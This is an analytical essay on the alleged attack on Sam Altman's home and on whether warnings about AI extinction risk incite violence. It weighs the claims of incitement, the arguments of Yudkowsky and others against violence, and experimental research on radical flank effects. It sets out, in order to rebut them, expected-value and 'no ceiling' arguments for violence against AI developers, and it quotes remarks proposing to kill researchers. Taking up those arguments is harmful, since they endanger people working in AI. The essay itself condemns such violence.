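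Her account is more careful than saying that PauseAI or Yudkowsky told somebody to attack Altman. It seems to fit what the public knows of Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old with recent mental health problems who had written about extinction, but those facts would look the same if he fell ill first and then became fixated on AI. If her account is right, he grew more violent as he took in more warnings. Testing this would require a dated history of what he read, which the public record doesn't contain.

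Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, objected to treating the company's critics as one group. His objection deserves some weight because Moreno-Gama allegedly threatened to kill people at Wolfe's workplace. OpenAI's critics include people who fear extinction, artists who object to their work being used as training data, neighbors of proposed data centers, and former employees who think the company is careless. They often disagree, and some think talk of extinction is a marketing trick. Treating them all as suspects because of Moreno-Gama's alleged views makes even less sense than blaming the people who share those views.

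In June 2017 James Hodgkinson, who had volunteered for Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, opened fire on Republican members of Congress at a baseball practice and gravely wounded one of them. Sanders condemned the shooting. Hodgkinson's tie to the campaign was stronger than Moreno-Gama's tie to PauseAI, which was 34 messages on an open chat server, but few people now think the shooting discredits Sanders's supporters or his views on health care. Those who blamed PauseAI for Moreno-Gama should be able to explain why Sanders's campaign deserves more lenient treatment.

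### Did fear of AI cause the attack?

The evidence for a causal link is stronger here than in the other cases. The Zizians' alleged victims had nothing to do with building AI, and Kirchner has never given his side. Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters, and carried a document about extinction. If those allegations are true, it would be unreasonable to call AI incidental. The mental health evidence does not eliminate the link, although some defenders of the field would like it to.

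The illness does change how much the ideas explain. People with psychosis often build delusions out of whatever is prominent around them, and in 2026 that included AI. If he had fallen ill in another decade, he might have fixated on a president or a film star. In 1981 John Hinckley shot Ronald Reagan to impress the actress Jodie Foster, whom he had watched repeatedly in the film *Taxi Driver*. The film was probably a cause of the shooting, in the sense that Hinckley would have done something else without it. Most people would still regard his illness as the more important cause, and a jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity.

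The comparison with Hinckley is inexact because people who warn about AI want to be believed and usually want their readers to act, while nobody presented *Taxi Driver* as a factual warning that the audience needed to act on. This difference makes it more plausible that the warnings shaped what the attacker did. It is also the best reason to take Weiss-Blatt's mechanism seriously even if Ward is right about the psychosis, since illness and ideas could both have been necessary.

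Ward's description of a formerly peaceful campaigner suggests that something changed. If he changed soon after his parents noticed symptoms, while reading the same things as before, illness explains more of the change. If his messages and reading grew more extreme over many months while he was apparently well, radicalization explains more. Prosecutors presumably have his devices, and the defense has medical records, so a trial might produce evidence on this. Until then, no one can say with confidence how much each contributed.

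Even if fear of AI contributed to the attack, it doesn't follow that a particular group did. Newspapers, novels, films and the heads of AI companies have all spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction. People generally join PauseAI's server because they are already worried about AI, so he may well have been worried before he joined. His 34 messages there, one of which was flagged as ambiguous, don't show that his beliefs formed or hardened on the server, which is what anyone blaming PauseAI for them would need to show.

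### Inspiration and incitement

American law has a strict test for incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The court held that a state can punish the advocacy of force only if the speaker is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it protected a protester who had shouted about taking the street later, partly because "later" did not specify a time.

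Ordinary warnings about AI fall far short of this test. Someone who writes an article predicting extinction isn't asking readers to break a law, let alone immediately. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky advocated force, but by governments. John Sherman endorsed a crime when he talked about burning down AI labs, but he gave no time or place, so his remark would probably be legal, as would a lot of vile speech. The Supreme Court made the test narrow because the penalty is prison, and a speaker can stay within the law and still deserve blame.

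In judging a speaker morally, it seems more useful to ask what the speaker contributed. If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama needed to believe that AI would probably kill everyone, that killing Altman would help prevent it, and that he was entitled to kill. Most people in the field express only the first belief, and many put the chance of extinction far below what "impending" implies. A writer who also expresses the second and third comes close to recommending murder. Sherman expressed something like them, applied to buildings, which is why his remark was indefensible, although no one has reported that Moreno-Gama heard it. Some critics reply that the first belief logically leads to the other two, but the facts of this case can't settle that ethical claim.

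Speech that portrays particular people as murderers falls between merely warning of a danger and recommending violence. The Stop AI protester who called a conference speaker a murderer did not ask anyone to hurt him. But most people think it is sometimes right to use force against a murderer, so a listener might conclude that it would be right to use force against him. Activists can describe what a company is doing and why it is dangerous without using that word. After Kirchner, those who keep using it can't easily claim that a violent response would be unforeseeable.

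Audience matters too. A technical paper on how models deceive their users reaches a few thousand specialists, while a viral video about the end of the world reaches millions of people, some of them in crisis. It is reasonable to expect the video's makers to state the uncertainty honestly and mention lawful things a worried viewer can do, but not to expect them to stay silent. Any alarming message that reaches millions will reach some people who are unwell, even if it is a true warning about climate change or a new virus.

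The clearest advocacy of violence in the affair is in the document attributed to Moreno-Gama, which contains a list of names and addresses and an appeal to others. Someone who reposts that list with approval is much closer to incitement than anyone at PauseAI has been shown to be.

### The labs' own warnings

Several people answered the accusations by pointing out that the leaders of AI companies have issued the same warnings. In a blog post in February 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In May 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

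Telling the public that AI may kill everyone should not count as incitement. Altman has given that warning himself, so by that standard he helped to incite the attack on his own home, which is a grotesque conclusion. A warning from the head of OpenAI also probably carries more authority with an anxious reader than one from a protest group he found online, and it could be enough to frighten him without PauseAI.

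Critics can reply that lab executives who mention extinction usually offer reassurance that they are working to prevent it. PauseAI, by contrast, says that the work itself is the danger and has to stop. An anxious reader who believes PauseAI therefore has more reason to feel that nobody responsible is in charge, and somewhat more reason to be angry at the people building AI. This difference could justify asking more care of activists than of executives.

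But PauseAI also gives frightened people something lawful to do. They can march, write to a legislator or help organize a local chapter, and they will meet others who tell them that violence is wrong and stupid. Altman's 2015 post and the one-sentence statement give ordinary readers no similar way to act. It isn't clear which message is more likely to lead an unstable person to violence, and nobody seems to have measured it.

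A standard that condemns only speech endorsing violence or singling out individuals as killers would clear Altman, Amodei, Elmore and nearly every safety researcher, but not Sherman's remark. A stricter standard that faults Elmore for "raising the stakes about doom", as Weiss-Blatt put it, would also fault Altman's blog post. To apply it consistently, Lehane and OpenAI would have to ask Altman to stop saying such things or show that he no longer believes them.

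## Whether belief in extinction risk commits anyone to violence

Some critics think anyone who sincerely believes AI will cause extinction ought to favor violence, so careful wording makes little difference. If these critics are right, PauseAI, Yudkowsky and others who condemn attacks are either confused or dishonest, and labs and governments have some reason to avoid the whole field.

### The argument

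A newsletter essay from the days after the attack on Altman's home, The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, makes the case directly. Put as numbered steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. If companies keep building more powerful AI, it will probably kill everyone.
2. The greater a harm is, the more extreme the acts that people may commit to prevent it.
3. Lawful ways of preventing this harm are failing.
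4. So people who believe all this should accept violence, and those who condemn it are inconsistent or insincere.

The Dossier concludes that the groups are inconsistent. It describes their condemnations of violence as seemingly sincere, but argues that they have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action" and have never said what they would do if democracy proved too slow.

Emile Torres, who once promoted longtermism, argued in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* in 2023 that a utilitarian might justify nearly anything to protect a future that could contain almost infinite good, because utilitarians judge acts by the total good they produce. Torres borrows an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity.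 A president who weighs that chance against the value of humanity's future might decide to kill everyone in Germany.

In Häggström's thought experiment, a president considers a strike on Germany that would kill more than 80 million people but remove a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If he counts only the 8 billion people alive today, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so he should not strike. The strike looks worthwhile only if he also counts the vast number of people who might live in the far future and is willing to kill on the basis of that calculation. Someone can be terrified of extinction without accepting either step. Häggström, who is sympathetic to longtermism, used the example to warn politicians against taking such calculations literally. Ozy Brennan, the rationalist who wrote about the Zizians, complains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres's case for the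 danger rests mainly on thought experiments like this one.

Lawfare disputed the first step, calling the central thesis of Yudkowsky's latest book unproven. But the critics worry about people who already believe in the danger, and disputing it is no answer to them.

### Why an attack would leave the danger in place

The argument's conclusion follows only if violence would make extinction less likely, and none of the first three steps includes that claim. *Taking political violence seriously*, a post on LessWrong, supplies it by reconstructing the reasoning of the writer's friend, who said that if he thought superintelligence was possible, he would want to kill everyone building it. In this reconstruction, he assumed that attacks would make the public take the problem seriously and scare researchers into stopping. That assumption is a prediction about how people would react, and the number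 of lives at stake is not evidence for it.

Suppose an attack lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, that saves 8,000 lives on average. But suppose it also turns the public against regulation, which raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. That loses 80,000 lives on average. Higher stakes magnify the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success, so knowing the stakes doesn't show whether an attack would help or do harm.

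Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence would be a mistake. He published the essay on LessWrong on April 13, three days after the attack. He starts from the claim that a superintelligence could kill people anywhere on Earth, wherever its computers were. A city that drove out its AI companies would be no safer, because a data center in Iceland could produce the same system.

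He then argues that everyone in the industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire him and find someone else. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, so if one AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. And if the scientist who was about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

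In many other causes, partial success does some good. Preventing one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But Yudkowsky thinks that if 5% of AI research were shut down, everyone would still die, slightly later. He expects the delay to be less than 5% because adding researchers doesn't speed up the work in proportion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that only a rule that applies everywhere could remove the danger. He wants a treaty under which governments would gather specialized AI chips into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. States would have to enforce it, if necessary with the airstrikes he described in TIME. He thinks this differs from private violence because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid the penalty. Nobody can predict or avoid a private attack such as a firebombing, so these attacks frighten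 the public and drive away supporters the movement would need to get a treaty.

Yudkowsky also notes that some advocates of faster AI development have taunted their opponents for not being violent. He tells young readers that these people would hardly do so if they expected violence to slow AI down. This is good advice for someone stung by the taunts, but people who post taunts online often have not thought about the consequences.

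His view that individual companies hardly matter predates the attack, so he did not invent it as an excuse. In an earlier New York Times interview, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, he said that OpenAI's management was worse than the rest of the industry and that some of Anthropic's employees were better. He then said that "none of this makes a difference" and that the law should treat all the companies the same.

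*Taking political violence seriously* is mostly about attacks by individuals, but it also considers whether a large conspiracy could do what one person can't. The conspiracy would need thousands of people willing to commit murder or sabotage. They would all have to keep the plan secret and act in perhaps a single night, before the AI companies improved their security. A treaty also takes a lot of coordination, but its supporters can work in public and start with smaller laws. Anyone capable of organizing the conspiracy could probably get the treaty more easily.

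### Objections to the practical argument

Yudkowsky compares violence against AI companies to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. *Taking political violence seriously* rightly calls this a poor analogy. Killing puppies has no connection with cancer, while killing researchers might slow their work, at least for a while. Yudkowsky allows for a slight delay, and one reader of his essay pointed out that a few extra months could be valuable if governments used them to pass a law. It is therefore too strong to say that violence wouldn't work. His case depends on the claim that an attack would do the movement more harm than the delay would do good.

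He bases this on unnamed statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, and several readers asked which statistics he meant. One argued that the research is probably biased, because nobody wants to write a paper concluding that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve it. The historical record may be biased too, because violent revolutionaries who win tend to justify or hide what they did, and governments have a strong incentive to tell dissatisfied people that only peaceful methods succeed.

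These objections are fair, but they only weaken the evidence that violence fails. They provide no evidence that it would succeed against an industry spread over several countries. Another reader, who had reviewed the studies, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but gave only a 40% chance that violent ones backfire. These are one person's estimates, and they concern protests rather than attempted murder, but they are still a problem for anyone whose only objection to violence is practical. If an attack would probably do nothing, but might help a little and might do harm, someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved could persuade himself to carry it out.

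Another reader mentioned the 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, which many people excused and which started a wide debate about health insurance. The killing is good evidence that violence attracts attention, but it is less clear that such attention would persuade the United States and China to sign a treaty.

### Are lawful means failing?

The Dossier asks what people who believe in extinction risk would do if lawful means failed, and one of Yudkowsky's readers asked him much the same thing. His essay implies that everyone would probably die and that attacks would not prevent it. This answer is consistent, though people may find it depressing. As another reader noted, the American and Chinese governments would both use force to protect their AI projects, and defeating two militaries is harder than winning a vote.

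It also seems too early to say that the law has failed. Yudkowsky says he told the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centers that a data center abroad would be just as dangerous. They later added a provision to stop chip exports to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that he might have influenced them. He also points out that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship, which some people in the 1940s thought impossible. A reader replied that this happened only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. With AI, there may be no survivable disaster first, so the comparison is less comforting than Yudkowsky makes it sound.

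Even someone who accepts violence as a last resort has to decide when that point has arrived. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses this problem with would-be dictators, who push boundaries so gradually that no single act seems to justify an armed uprising. A frightened person has the opposite problem, because every week brings a new AI model or a stalled bill, and any of them can look like proof that peaceful methods can no longer work.

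### Do greater harms justify more extreme acts?

Utilitarians come closest to accepting the second step, and many effective altruists lean toward utilitarianism, so the criticism has some basis. But a person can fear extinction without being a utilitarian. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that "for standard utilitarians," reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four. Torres has quoted the line without that qualification.

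Most people think some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, and few people change their minds if the number is fifty. Some philosophers think such acts can be permissible when the stakes are high enough, and the end of humanity would qualify. But even they would permit a killing only if it averted the catastrophe, and there is no good reason to think killing an AI executive would.

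The right to defend others usually justifies force only when the force would stop an immediate threat and there is no lawful alternative. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay came close to invoking this right, writing that where people have no lawful recourse, we should not even hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who "seem to be trying to kill everyone." But a chief executive asleep at home poses no immediate threat, and his company would replace him within days.

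Many opponents of abortion believe that doctors kill hundreds of thousands of children in the United States every year, and that the law permits it. They can't argue, as Yudkowsky does, that attacks would be pointless, because they believe each abortion prevented saves a life. Nearly all of them still condemn the murder of doctors, and even someone who rejects all their beliefs about abortion can find that position consistent. Someone who fears extinction from AI can likewise reject violence without contradiction.

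Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and thinks AI will likely kill everyone, makes the moral case against violence most bluntly in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He says that political violence is ineffective and that it would be immoral even if it worked. His only exception is the state's enforcement of the law.

Mowshowitz also objects to the accusation, which he considers the worst of all, that people who say violence won't work without adding that it is wrong must secretly favor it. He explains that they emphasize that it won't work because nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong. This is a reasonable defense, but an argument from ineffectiveness is still weaker than a moral one, because someone with no other reason for restraint could abandon it when the facts change. *Taking political violence seriously* also calls violence immoral, but admits there is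 a case for pressing a button that would halt AI indefinitely and kill millions of people.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay explained why this unsettles people. When they expect to hear that terrorism is wrong and instead get a long argument that it wouldn't work, they suspect that the speaker could be argued into anything. A lab manager deciding whether to invite in an outside researcher might well feel the same. But a person seriously considering violence has presumably already decided that morality permits it, and Mowshowitz's flat condemnation gives him nothing to think about. It makes sense for the field to use both the moral and the practical argument.

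### The case for firm rules

Even a utilitarian has a reason not to act on a calculation that favors murder, because the calculation is probably wrong. In a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", Yudkowsky argued that people evolved to convince themselves that seizing power or breaking rules would benefit everyone, when it would mostly benefit them. Anyone who concludes that they must do something terrible for the greater good should therefore suspect their reasoning first. Yudkowsky linked to that essay when people asked whether he would support terrorism if it were practical.

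Suppose a thousand people each conclude, with equal confidence, that some killing would save the world, and one of them is right. If they all act, 999 of them commit a pointless murder, and each murder makes the public less willing to listen to warnings about AI. That harm to the cause could easily outweigh whatever the one correct killer achieves. A firm rule against killing prevents all of this, though it gives the wrong answer in one case.

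Firm rules against violence also let people trust each other enough to cooperate, and people who think the world may be ending need that trust more than usual. Rival labs, governments and activists can't negotiate if each has to wonder whether another has calculated that an assassination is justified.

### Whether the condemnations are sincere

Torres has some evidence that the rule is less firm than it sounds. In 2023 someone asked Yudkowsky whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan laboratory that some people suspect of causing the Covid pandemic. According to Truthdig, he replied that he thought there was about a 50% chance the lab had killed a few million people. He said he would "probably" bomb it if he could do so secretly, and then throw up a lot, but that if people were going to see it, it would not be worth the loss of credibility on AI.

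The reply is hard to reconcile with an absolute rule against private violence. It concerns an imaginary case in which he could go back to 2019 knowing about the pandemic, and a real attacker never has that knowledge. But the only objection he mentioned concerned his own credibility, so critics can reasonably ask how firm his rule is. He is clearer in his 2026 essay, though he again writes much more about consequences than about right and wrong.

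Torres also describes leaked minutes from an invitation-only AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022. In the minutes, someone proposes "be Ted Kaczynski" as a solution, referring to the American who mailed bombs to scientists and others for 17 years. A later entry lists the strategy "We kill all AI researchers." Participants noted that such plans could be harmful for AI governance. One entry ends in "lol", and Torres concedes that nobody can tell how serious the participants were. Even as jokes, these remarks are ugly, and a lab whose staff were the targets would have good reason to ask who attended.

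This evidence concerns one writer and one workshop, so it can't show that everyone else who condemns violence is lying. Stop AI reported its own cofounder to the police, which people who secretly approved of attacks would be unlikely to do.

### Readers who accept the argument anyway

The argument that extinction risk justifies violence can persuade someone even if it is invalid. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* reports that Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, called himself a "crusader" after reading AI's critics, including Yudkowsky. In online chats he allegedly suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing Thompson. He also told a podcast interviewer that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means" before considering violence.

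If these reports are accurate, they are the closest thing to a public history of how his views developed, but they can't show what he would have done without the reading or the illness. The podcast remark is the most worrying part because it sounds moderate but left him to judge when peaceful means had run out.

In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, calls the attack the "predictable endpoint" of the ideology. But nobody can control everyone who sympathizes with a cause, as Dorf on Law's *What's Wrong With Political Violence?* (2022) pointed out after a man angry about abortion allegedly set out to kill Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Quieter warnings about extinction wouldn't remove the danger. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, also traces possible violence over AI to grievances about the economy,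 state power and personal life.

Writers can still make a misreading less likely. In *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists*, the journalist Katherine Dee doubts that anyone would find a murderer at the rationalists' center in Berkeley, and worries more about people who pick up the ideas second-hand. They may see only a clip or screenshot of a warning and never reach the paragraph that condemns violence, so it helps to say in the warning itself that attacks are wrong and would do no good. Mowshowitz also wants people to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying after an attack that the labs brought it on themselves, even if they believe it.

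Forums have a harder decision to make about people who openly argue for violence. In *There should be a discussion about LW's policy to allow...*, Samin says that one LessWrong user who did so had described himself as having "always been violent". Samin wants LessWrong to delete specific calls for violence because he fears that the few readers who agree will find one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, prefers to leave general arguments for violence up so that everyone can see other users reject them. He thinks that if the moderators deleted them all, readers might suspect that the community secretly agreed. But he said he would probably delete an invitation to join a firebombing and report it to the police. The moderators had already stopped the user Samin described from sending private messages.

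## What experiments show about a violent fringe and a movement's moderates

People who fear AI can reject violence without contradicting themselves and still lose partners when a stranger who shares their fear attacks someone. Social scientists have studied how outsiders treat a movement's peaceful members when others in the movement turn to extreme tactics. Most of that research covers movements concerned with animals, the climate and civil rights, so how well it applies to AI depends on how similar the cases are.

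### Two opposite reactions

Suppose an official reads that a man who feared AI attacked an executive's home, and the next day gets an email from a university researcher who also thinks AI is dangerous. The official may put the two in the same category and avoid both. This is stigma by association, and psychologists call the process behind it assimilation. The official may instead compare the researcher with the attacker and find her very sensible, which psychologists call contrast. When contrast wins moderates more support, sociologists call the result a positive radical flank effect, where the "radical flank" is a movement's extreme wing.

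Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) suggest in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that contrast should be more likely when people hear about both groups at about the same time, and assimilation when more time passes in between. Moderates can encourage contrast by publicly separating themselves from the extremists, while opponents can encourage assimilation by persuading people that the two groups are one. A label like "doomer" helps opponents do this.

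Contrast also works only if observers know there are two groups. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks contrast may work best in large movements such as the climate movement, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. AI safety is smaller and less familiar, and many people who have read about both PauseAI and Stop AI probably couldn't say how they differ.

### What violence costs the group that uses it

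The effect on the violent group itself is much less disputed. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018) gave 800 people a scenario modeled on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, people thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less. In some cases, their violence also increased support for the white nationalists, according to Stanford News (2018). Violence by the white nationalists didn't change opinions of them, because people already considered them extremely unreasonable.

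By the same logic, an attack on an AI company may win the company sympathy. The result for the white nationalists also suggests that the attack would mostly damage AI safety's reputation among people who had a decent opinion of the field before, because those who already think it is a cult have little respect for it anyway.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, found that extreme protest reduced support for movements across six experiments, which had 3,399 participants according to the psychology site Psyciencia. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Support fell even among natural sympathizers, according to a summary of the research, *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020). The researchers counted an action as extreme if people saw it as harmful, highly disruptive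 or both, which included blocking a highway as well as vandalism. A movement can therefore lose support without hurting anybody. The dilemma is that extreme actions also attract more attention than moderate ones.

It is less clear whether the damage is limited to the group responsible. Jarren Nylund and his colleagues ran two studies of disruptive climate protest, with 178 and 511 people. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that the protests could alienate people from the activists, but that the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement. Simpson and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, say that violence and property destruction can also reduce support for the activists' goals.

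### A peaceful group described next to a violent one

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments to test how a radical group affects moderates. Participants read about one activist group and then another. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group's tactics were moderate or radical, and did the same for its aims. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was peaceful, so any difference in how people rated it could be attributed to what they had read about the first.

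In two experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, people who had read about radical tactics saw the peaceful group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. In the climate experiment, they were also more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. Support for broader goals, such as climate policies, did not fall in either experiment. The effect was about the same for Republicans and Democrats.

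Radical aims had no consistent effect on the peaceful group, so the benefit came from radical tactics. If the result carries over to AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not affect how people see PauseAI, but Stop AI members blocking doors might make PauseAI look better.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of more serious violence. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups campaigning for the same thing. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. Comparing the first version with the third shows what the larger group gains or loses from having violent allies. The British experiment was about a university that had cut back on green food, and the American one was about fracking in a Utah county.

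The table gives the gain in support for the peaceful group in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Experiment | What the violent or radical group did | People compared | Gain for the peaceful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | Blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails at meat trucks, sometimes advocated violence | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Damaged company property, threw stones and bottles at employees' cars | 1,656 | 0.14 |
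| Dasch and colleagues, campus food | Harassed people and injured a security guard | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | Rioted, vandalized the mayor's house, destroyed company property | 305 | 0.16, not statistically significant |

A gain of 0.14 is small. If you picked one person who had read about the radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would support the peaceful group more strongly about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The radicals also lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 of a point on a seven-point scale and raised support for the peaceful group by 0.24.

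The fracking result is almost the same size as the two from Simpson and colleagues, but it could be due to chance, because the comparison includes only about 300 people and the margin of error is roughly 0.2 either way. The campus food result is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't match the others, and a dispute about catering is very different from an attempted murder.

Some details in both papers suggest that assimilation was also at work. In the campus food experiment, people supported the peaceful group more when it appeared beside the violent one, but they also rated it as slightly more extreme. This fits poorly with the theory that the group gains support because it looks less extreme. In the climate experiment, once Simpson and colleagues controlled for how much support people thought the peaceful group had from others, the remaining direct effect of radical tactics on support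 was negative. They interpreted this as a partial tendency to assimilate that other effects had outweighed.

In the fracking experiment, the peaceful group gained support among people who cared a lot about the environment but not among those who cared little. That difference was not statistically significant, so it may not be real. If it is, a radical flank helps moderates mainly with people who already agree with them, and would do little to win over a skeptical official.

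A bigger problem is that the experiments made the two groups unusually easy to tell apart. People read about them minutes apart, under separate names, and answered questions to check that they had understood. Dasch and colleagues removed people who failed those checks, and told readers of their fracking article that the movement had split over tactics. But after the lockdown at OpenAI, a reader could see a headline about "anti-AI extremists" that named no group. These experiments are good evidence that contrast can happen when people keep the groups separate, but they can't show how often people do.

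### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known evidence from a real campaign concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) examined whether the blockade changed opinions of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again just after it. Ostarek and colleagues published a journal article on the survey in 2024.

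Social Change Lab reports that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise proves little by itself, because a United Nations climate conference was in the news during the same fortnight. So the researchers also looked at individual responses, and found that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to be the ones who had warmed to Friends of the Earth. A link that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

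This still isn't an experiment, so hearing more about climate change could explain the warmer feelings. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both climate change and Just Stop Oil. The researchers reply that such a person should also have become keener on climate policies, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil wasn't associated with more support for them. That's reasonable, but it doesn't rule out every other difference between people who noticed the protests and people who didn't.

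The effect is also smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 of a point, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 of a point more support for Friends of the Earth. The product is about 0.02 of a point, while support rose by 0.06. So even if the whole association is causal, Just Stop Oil accounts for roughly a third of the increase. The researchers add that asking about the two groups one after the other in their survey may have sharpened the contrast.

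They also saw signs of polarization. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with slightly less support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with more support among those who identified strongly with it. The trend was weak, but like the fracking experiment, it suggests that radicals help moderates least among people who were already skeptical.

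Just Stop Oil's M25 campaign was disruptive but not violent. A few people climbed onto gantries over the road and held up traffic, which is much closer to Guido Reichstadter's week on a bridge in Washington than to a firebomb at someone's home. Waging Nonviolence (2022) reports that, across three surveys, support for the group fell until only 18.1% backed its protests, while support for its climate policies held up. But it warns that tactics verging on violence might have a different effect, because researchers have more often found that they lose public support.

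### Real violence

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) compared the effects of peaceful and violent protests by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. Violent protests had the opposite effect, and he estimates that in 1968 they moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans, enough to decide the election.

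Places with riots differed from places without them in many ways, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of the riots. Rain keeps people off the streets and is unrelated to local politics. If places that happened to stay dry had more violence and then voted more Republican, the violence is a likely cause. The method assumes that the rain didn't affect votes months later in any other way, which seems plausible but is hard to prove.

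Wasow thinks the press explains much of the change. Nonviolent protests led newspapers and politicians to talk about civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Violent protests led them to talk about crime and disorder. In mid-1963, 48% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem, but by August 1967 about 41% named what Wasow calls "social control".

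The voters who switched in 1968 punished a political party that had not rioted but was allied with the peaceful movement. This looks like assimilation on a national scale. But in Blei's article about the paper, the political scientist Ryan Enos warns against drawing lessons too quickly, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and racial tension was close to its peak for the century. A fire on a driveway gate is also a much smaller event than a riot, and most voters have no settled opinion about AI safety that it could change.

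Other research on real violence has mixed results. Dasch and colleagues cite findings that a Green Party lost votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. They also cite a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests that predicted more support for the protesters' policies among conservatives who lived near a mix of peaceful and violent protest. Another study found that armed groups had no significant effect on the success of mass nonviolent campaigns.

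The evidence that a radical flank helps a movement's moderates is therefore reasonably good for disruption and much weaker for violence. AI safety advocates shouldn't expect to benefit from the attack on Altman's home, and anyone who hoped to help moderates through violence would be relying on small effects from surveys about fictional groups.

### When customers punish an innocent company

Research on business scandals comes closer to the question of who will work with whom, because it looks at customers who took their money elsewhere. In the early 2000s, a series of scandals hit Skandia, a Swedish insurance company, including one over cheap rental apartments for relatives of its top managers. Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve (2009) studied what happened to a separate mutual fund company that Skandia owned.

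The fund company had done nothing wrong, but customers withdrew their money anyway. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they also withdrew money from other fund companies owned by insurers, even though neither those companies nor their owners were involved in the scandals. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) quote the original paper's description of this as a "contagion of judgment" that spreads from the guilty to "others the audience members see as related".

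The customers seem to have judged the funds by who owned them, which is easy to look up but is a poor guide to how a fund is run. In AI safety, the facts that are easy to look up are who paid for a project, whether its staff post on LessWrong, and whether its website mentions existential risk. A grant from effective altruists could therefore expose a careful research group to a scandal elsewhere in that movement, roughly as being owned by an insurer exposed the funds.

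Some customers who left when press coverage was at its worst may also have hurt themselves by missing better-than-average returns. A lab that drops a good outside evaluator because of someone else's crime would likewise miss any faults the evaluator would have found.

Labs should be slower to stop working with safety researchers than Skandia's customers were to leave its funds, because a lab may find only a handful of people able to do a particular test, while a saver can move to a similar fund in an afternoon. Labs also have less reason to do so, since Skandia owned the fund company, a much closer tie than any between Daniel Moreno-Gama and a safety researcher.

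### Why public opinion is a poor guide to a lab's decision

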